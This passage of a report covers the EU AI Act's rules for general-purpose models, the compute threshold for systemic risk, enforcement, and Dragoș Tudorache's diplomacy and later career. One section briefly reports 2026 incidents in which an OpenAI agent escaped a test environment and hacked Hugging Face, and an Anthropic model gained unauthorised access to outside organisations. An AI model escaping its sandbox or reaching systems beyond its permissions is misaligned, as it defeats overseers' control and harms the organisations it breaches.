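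The centre also estimated what disclosure would cost. It judged that most items, such as a model's size and the computing power used to train it, would cost almost nothing to disclose because developers already have the information. Describing the training data would cost more. The centre left out legal staff and could not estimate the cost of the stricter tier, so its estimate addresses only part of the companies' complaint.

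On 15 November, Benifei considered leaving foundation models out of the text and letting a future AI body and later Commission acts deal with them, but said this was not what he wanted. Tudorache did not want to rely on companies' voluntary promises.

### Two tiers and a number

On 19 November, the Commission offered a compromise that kept the tiers but reduced the duties. It proposed codes of practice and suggested measuring systemic risk by computing power at first, but did not mention sanctions. Negotiators settled the matter in the December trilogue, and the final law has both tiers and fines.

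Every developer of a general-purpose AI model must document it for the authorities and for firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Developers who release a model openly, including its weights (the numbers that training produces), do not have to supply this documentation, according to the European Commission's *Article 53*. They lose this exemption if the model poses systemic risk.

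Developers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, test them adversarially, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. According to the law firm Steptoe's guide *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024), they must evaluate a model before it first goes on the market and reduce its risks throughout its life. This tier includes most of the risk-related duties that Article 28b had imposed on all foundation model developers.

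The law presumes systemic risk when a developer has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train a model. Engineers usually estimate the total as

operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the pieces of words it reads in training. For every token, the computer performs roughly two operations per parameter to process the text and four to work out how to adjust the model.

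Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold of 10^25. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on the same text takes 3.6 × 10^25 operations, more than three times the threshold. At 15 trillion tokens, a model crosses the threshold at about 111 billion parameters. The smaller model would also cross it if trained on 17 trillion tokens.

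This is a technical criterion of the kind Tudorache had asked for, although the idea of using computing power was in the Commission's compromise text and there is no sign that it came from him. Its advantage is that a developer can calculate the figure before training begins. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the condition. The law contains a criterion, as Parliament wanted, but the Commission can change the number as the technology develops.

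Tudorache had wanted criteria that "accurately classify" models, and the threshold does less well on accuracy. It measures the computing used to train a model, so a developer with better data or methods can build an equally capable model and stay below the threshold. It doesn't account for how many people use the model or for what happens after training, when a company may connect the model to the internet or let it work for hours unsupervised. The 100-billion-parameter model would have the same computing total even if a thousand employers relied on it to rank applicants.

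Stanford CRFM had recommended basing the upper tier on a model's effects, measured for instance by the number of users or of high-risk products that depend on it. That would track harm more closely, but regulators would have to wait until a model had spread. The final law partly makes up for the weakness of its numerical threshold. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk after considering its autonomy or the tools it can use, among other factors listed in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it poses no such risk, according to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*.

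Tudorache had proposed to keep the duties and narrow the definition. Lawmakers instead kept a broad definition and varied the duties, which has much the same effect for the most powerful models.

### From a code of practice to the first investigation

The rules for models took effect on 2 August 2025. A code of practice published the month before describes measures that developers can take to comply. They may choose other methods, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). France, Germany and Italy had wanted mandatory self-regulation through a code instead of rules in the law. Under the final arrangement, the code is optional but the legal duties behind it are binding.

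For a year the Commission could do little to enforce the rules on foundation models. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* that it planned to rely partly on alerts from a panel of independent scientists. Its full powers began in August 2026. It can evaluate models, fine their developers and restrict a model's access to the EU market, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

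The Commission first used these powers that same month, when it asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, did not name the companies, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

Two incidents that summer were a harder test of the rules. An OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model, also during testing, gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but that the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. In its early requests to developers of advanced models,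 the Commission asked, among other things, whether they ran their models in environments the models could not escape.

Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. Uuk also describes an open letter in which three civil society groups pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, including how much computing power they used. The groups asked the EU to build the capacity to check these declarations.

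As of 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the replies. It could open formal investigations that month or in January, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

The companies' best defence may be the exclusion for research and development. Lawyers have questioned whether the law covers incidents during testing. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The duty to reduce risks throughout a model's life supports that reading, at least for a model that the company already sells. The duty is harder to apply to a model that the company has never released. Virkkunen considers the existing rules adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

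The incidents strengthen the case Tudorache made in 2023. No customer had chosen a risky application, so rules aimed only at applications would have done little to regulate the developers' precautions. The incidents also undermine his 2022 assumption that AI not yet on the market could not have effects the law needed to address. The exclusion for research preserves part of that assumption.

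## Binding rules, allied governments and his work after Parliament

When Tudorache argues for the AI Act, he usually cites everyday cases, such as a job application or a bank loan, and seldom rogue agents. He did so at length in May 2026, nearly two years after leaving Parliament, in an online discussion with teenagers that Burcă published as *Dragoș Tudorache tells young people that artificial intelligence should be viewed with optimism*.

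### Why he did not trust voluntary promises

Tudorache's first example was recruitment. Agencies had begun using algorithms to hire faster, then realised that the training data reflected old prejudices about sex, race and ethnicity. The algorithms repeated these prejudices and, he said, amplified them. His other main example was a bank that uses software to set loan interest rates. The customer wants some guarantee that the rate will not be higher than a neighbour's merely because of the data behind the software.

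Tudorache argued that if such risks are real, somebody has to limit them, and that Europeans had to choose between relying on companies' "moral compass" and writing rules. In his view, the EU had already tried the first option with social media. Ten or fifteen years ago, when the Islamic State group was spreading propaganda online, the EU asked the platforms to sign a voluntary code of conduct. They all agreed, but he said they were still not doing enough ten years later. He therefore wanted legal protection from AI's risks.

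He had made much the same argument to Axios, an American news outlet, in September 2023, though the failed code he cited then concerned misinformation. He was commenting on AI companies' promises to the White House, calling them a good start that "will not suffice". President Biden issued an executive order on AI the following month, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

Tudorache gave no figures for the platforms' conduct, and their record does not prove that AI companies would behave the same way. But his loan example supports a better argument than his own. A bank that dislikes its credit software can buy another product. A borrower who pays too much is not the software company's customer and usually cannot see how the program works, so the company has little commercial reason to look for bias against that borrower.

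The incidents of summer 2026 also support his position. Because the law is binding, the AI Office could require more than OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered.

He was less convincing about what the law already does. He told the teenagers that people should feel safer in Europe than in the United States, because algorithms on the European market come with guarantees and people can seek redress. But the duties for high-risk systems, including credit software, did not yet apply, and the next month Parliament approved the Digital Omnibus, which postponed them. Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, a group that campaigns on financial regulation, had used the loan example against the Commission's plans six months earlier. In Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025), Norwood warned that a biased model could cause someone to be denied a loan without their knowledge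 or consent.

### Cars, aircraft and medicines

Critics of the AI Act say that Europe made its companies less competitive by regulating AI before anyone else did. Tudorache replied that older industries have strict rules and still innovate. Carmakers, for example, must follow rules on brakes, seat belts and emissions, and research on cars continues. He said the same of aviation and medicines. He also argued that rules create trust, because people board a plane knowing that its maker had to meet requirements before selling it.

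This answers the claim that regulation stops innovation, but the critics are concerned with Europe's position relative to its rivals. An industry can keep improving under strict rules and still lose ground to competitors elsewhere. The AI Act applies to American and other foreign companies that sell in the EU, but a European start-up is likely to sell at home first and so has to comply earlier in its growth.

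Developers of high-risk AI also had no equivalent of the set tests that a carmaker's brakes have to pass, so a company could spend money preparing for the AI Act without knowing exactly what would count as compliance. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing from Parliament's research service (Niestadt, 2026), listed late technical standards and compliance tools among the problems that held up the law.

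In February 2026 the trade association DigitalEurope asked lawmakers to pass the postponement quickly and then review the law's structure separately. Its statement, *AI Act delay is not enough* (2026), mentioned machinery manufacturers and medical technology firms. These companies already worked under product safety rules of the kind Tudorache holds up as a model, so unfamiliarity with regulation cannot explain their complaints.

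Some evidence also supports him. The high-risk duties have never applied, so the cost of complying with them cannot explain Europe's position in AI, although the cost of preparing for them may have contributed. European start-ups already trailed their American and Chinese competitors in 2023, before lawmakers adopted the AI Act.

Digital rights groups thought lawmakers had given in to the competitiveness argument too easily. EDRi's *AI Omnibus deal* urged Parliament to reject the amendment and warned that EU digital law would stay open to pressure "whenever safeguards become inconvenient". Parliament passed the amendment anyway. Tudorache's comparison shows that rules and innovation can coexist, but not whether they could under this law, whose standards were unfinished.

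### The letter of April 2023

The competitiveness objection would matter less if other countries adopted similar rules, and Tudorache expected them to. He hoped for this mainly from democracies that share the EU's basic values, which EU officials call like-minded partners, and above all from the United States. He had wanted "AI diplomacy" with these partners since he chaired AIDA.

In April 2023 he put his name to a plan for this diplomacy. Members of the European Parliament's *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (2023) is the open letter that the AI Act's negotiators signed while they were rewriting the text to cover foundation models. The twelve signatories came from five political groups:

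- Renew Europe: Tudorache and Svenja Hahn
- Social democrats: Brando Benifei and Petar Vitanov
- European People's Party: Axel Voss, Deirdre Clune and Eva Maydell
- Greens: Sergey Lagodinsky, Kim van Sparrentak and Marcel Kolaja
- European Conservatives and Reformists: Kosma Złotowski and Rob Rooken

They wrote that the AI Act "could serve as a blueprint" for rules elsewhere. The law would cover the whole EU market, so a foreign company would have to follow it to sell there. A foreign government could also borrow from it, even if its legal tradition was different.

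The signatories explained that the AI Act was designed for specific risky uses and that very powerful general-purpose systems needed additional rules. They promised to write some into the Act, and called on Biden and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen to convene a world summit to agree on initial principles for developing, controlling and deploying such systems. The EU–US Trade and Technology Council, a forum for officials from both sides, was to prepare the agenda. The signatories also wanted the European Parliament and the US Congress involved, because legislators would have to turn any principles into law.

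The signatories asked democratic countries to consider how to govern, oversee and support the development of very powerful AI. They asked other countries, "including non-democratic ones", only to exercise restraint and responsibility. They did not name China, but it was the obvious case. Their plan would have made agreement easier, since democracies differ less with one another over surveillance and individual rights. But China would have had little reason to show restraint under principles it had no part in writing.

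The signatories took a middle position on extreme risks. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, had just called for a six-month halt to the development of the most powerful AI. The signatories shared some of its concerns and agreed that the subject needed urgent political attention, but they did not endorse the halt and objected to some "more alarmist statements".

The first promise led to Article 28b within days. Britain, rather than von der Leyen or Biden, convened a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and China took part.

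### Washington in September 2023

Tudorache visited Washington that September and met members of Congress and officials from the White House and the State Department. He told Axios that on earlier trips, people in Congress had not fully understood why the EU thought AI was urgent. This time he found a "driving energy" there that he had never seen before, which he thought had appeared in the previous nine months, roughly since the release of ChatGPT.

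Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had said the EU moved too fast. Tudorache answered that it had moved "just in time". He compared the Senate's working group on AI to discussions Europeans had held three years earlier, adding that he did not want to sound arrogant. He predicted that American rules would end up close to the EU's, although the United States might write them sector by sector instead of in one general law.

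The following spring he hosted a conference on AI, defence and geopolitics for nearly 400 guests at a chateau outside Brussels. Heikkilä interviewed him there for *A conversation with Dragoș Tudorache, the politician behind the AI Act* (MIT Technology Review, 2024) and found him in high spirits. The conference dealt partly with a subject outside the AI Act, which exempts systems used only for military purposes.

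Romania Insider's *Romanian member of the European Parliament spearheading EU's regulation of AI*, which summarised the interview, dates his interest in AI to 2015 and mentions *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about machines far more capable than people. In 2022 Tudorache had instead traced his interest to the article he read as interior minister. He may well have read both, but the Bostrom version suggests that extreme risks mattered more to his thinking than his work on the law indicates.

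By May 2026, before the summer's incidents, he sounded optimistic. He told the teenagers that AI would create more opportunities than risks, as earlier technologies had, and that it would remain "a tool in your hands".

### Allies in late 2026

In September 2026 the leaders and ministers of 21 countries, together with the Commission, called for tighter control of the most advanced AI models. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they want companies to test models before release and let qualified outside experts assess them. Governments would agree on common standards and share reports of serious incidents. The signatories also want UN members to consider a new international body that would set standards, check compliance and bring states together when AI reaches agreed levels of capability.

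Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and Singapore signed, but the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not. This split does not match the distinction between democracies and other states that Tudorache and his colleagues made in 2023. France is an EU member, and Japan and Britain are close partners. A missing signature does not prove opposition, though, since the British prime minister plans to seek his own global agreement through the G20.

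The United States is a clearer case. In Uuk's October newsletter, published by the Future of Life Institute, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, acknowledged that the US government opposed international regulation because it feared harm to innovation. Trump had called the idea that AI threatens human survival a "hoax". Virkkunen promised to keep pushing for an agreement and argued, much as Tudorache does, that good regulation builds the trust that innovation depends on.

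The EU now works through wider forums than those in the 2023 letter. Virkkunen named the G7, the G20 and the UN. The Brussels Times' *EU calls for global AI rules and UN reform amid rising conflicts* (2026) reports that António Costa, the president of the European Council, wants the UN to have a "central role" in setting global standards. A plan that began with a joint invitation from the EU and the US can hardly work while the US objects to its purpose.

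American politics may change again. In November the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, partly because voters were worried about AI and data centres. Uuk cites a Financial Times report that the EU hopes this will make a global pact more likely. Von der Leyen said working with Congress offered an opening but would take time. Tudorache told Axios that the EU and the US would end up close "sooner or later", but three years later American policy had moved further from the EU's.

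His hope that others would copy the AI Act has also been largely disappointed. According to Uuk, The New York Times concluded in September 2026, after more than 20 interviews, that the law had gone from a blueprint to a cautionary tale. Fears about competitiveness had slowed the law. Von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided whether to regulate further, partly because doing so might hurt Europe if other countries did not follow.

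### Leaving Parliament

Tudorache's term ended with the European elections of June 2024. By then he belonged to REPER, a small party that had split from USR, the larger party with which PLUS had merged. Former prime minister Dacian Cioloș headed REPER's list of candidates, according to Bursa's *Dacian Cioloş, head of the list of Reper for the European Parliament*. It is unclear whether Tudorache stood, and he does not seem to have explained his departure publicly. REPER won no seats, so he could not have kept his seat by running on its list. The party's leaders resigned after the vote, according to Actmedia's *REPER says it wants to start electoral alliance talks with USR* (2024).

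In March 2024, Kroet (2024) reported in *Commission to look for head of AI Office* that Tudorache and Lucilla Sioli, the Commission's director for AI and digital industry, were both possible heads of the AI Office. Kroet (2024) still mentioned both in May, in *Clarity on head of AI Office likely after summer*. Meanwhile, three of Tudorache's fellow negotiators, Van Sparrentak, Hahn and Voss (2024), questioned the Commission about the selection in *Selection procedure for and profile of the director*. They wrote that the head should be an international expert in the field with a proven record.

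Sioli got the job. On 13 June, Table.Media's *Executive Moves* (2024) relayed a report by the French outlet Contexte that Tudorache would instead lead the Office's AI safety unit, which tests and evaluates general-purpose models. Four days later, Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission's AI Office* (2024) reported that the Office had filled all but two of its positions. The safety post was one of the two still open. Bertuzzi's *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (2025) reported the appointment in December 2025 and noted that the post had been vacant since the Office was set up.

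Either Contexte's report was wrong or the plan fell through. None of these articles quotes Tudorache saying he wanted either post. He would have been a natural candidate because he had argued for central enforcement since 2022, but as head of the safety unit he would have helped apply rules he had negotiated.

### In Séjourné's cabinet

Tudorache joined the Commission later in 2024 as an adviser to Stéphane Séjourné, its executive vice-president for prosperity and industrial strategy. Séjourné had led Renew Europe in Parliament while Tudorache was negotiating the AI Act. A commissioner's cabinet is a small team of personal advisers who prepare decisions and follow the work of other commissioners. Wikipedia's description of Tudorache as a sitting member of Parliament is out of date.

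The European Commission gives his title as diplomatic adviser for economic security and tech sovereignty. His main duties include relations with the United States and China, trade negotiations, the screening of foreign investment, supplies of critical raw materials and EU enlargement. He also follows the work of other commissioners, including Virkkunen, on subjects such as cloud computing and AI, chips, cybersecurity and defence.

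The job suits the interest in AI and geopolitics that took him into Parliament, but it gives him no formal authority over the AI Act. It also covers a different side of relations with China from the 2023 letter, which was about restraint in developing powerful AI. His duties now include trade defence measures and a ban on products made with forced labour. La Lettre's *Commission vice-president's team helps shape EU trade response to China* (2026) reported in November that Séjourné's office was contributing to policy on trade with China, which the trade commissioner leads. Given his duties, Tudorache is probably involved.

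He appears to have said nothing in public about the Digital Omnibus. In the May 2026 discussion he criticised people who say early rules hold Europe back, but did not mention that lawmakers were about to postpone many of those rules. He would have had to be careful, since the Commission he works for had proposed the amendment. A colleague in the cabinet, Theresa-Sophie Stiegler, is responsible for simplification and omnibus packages.
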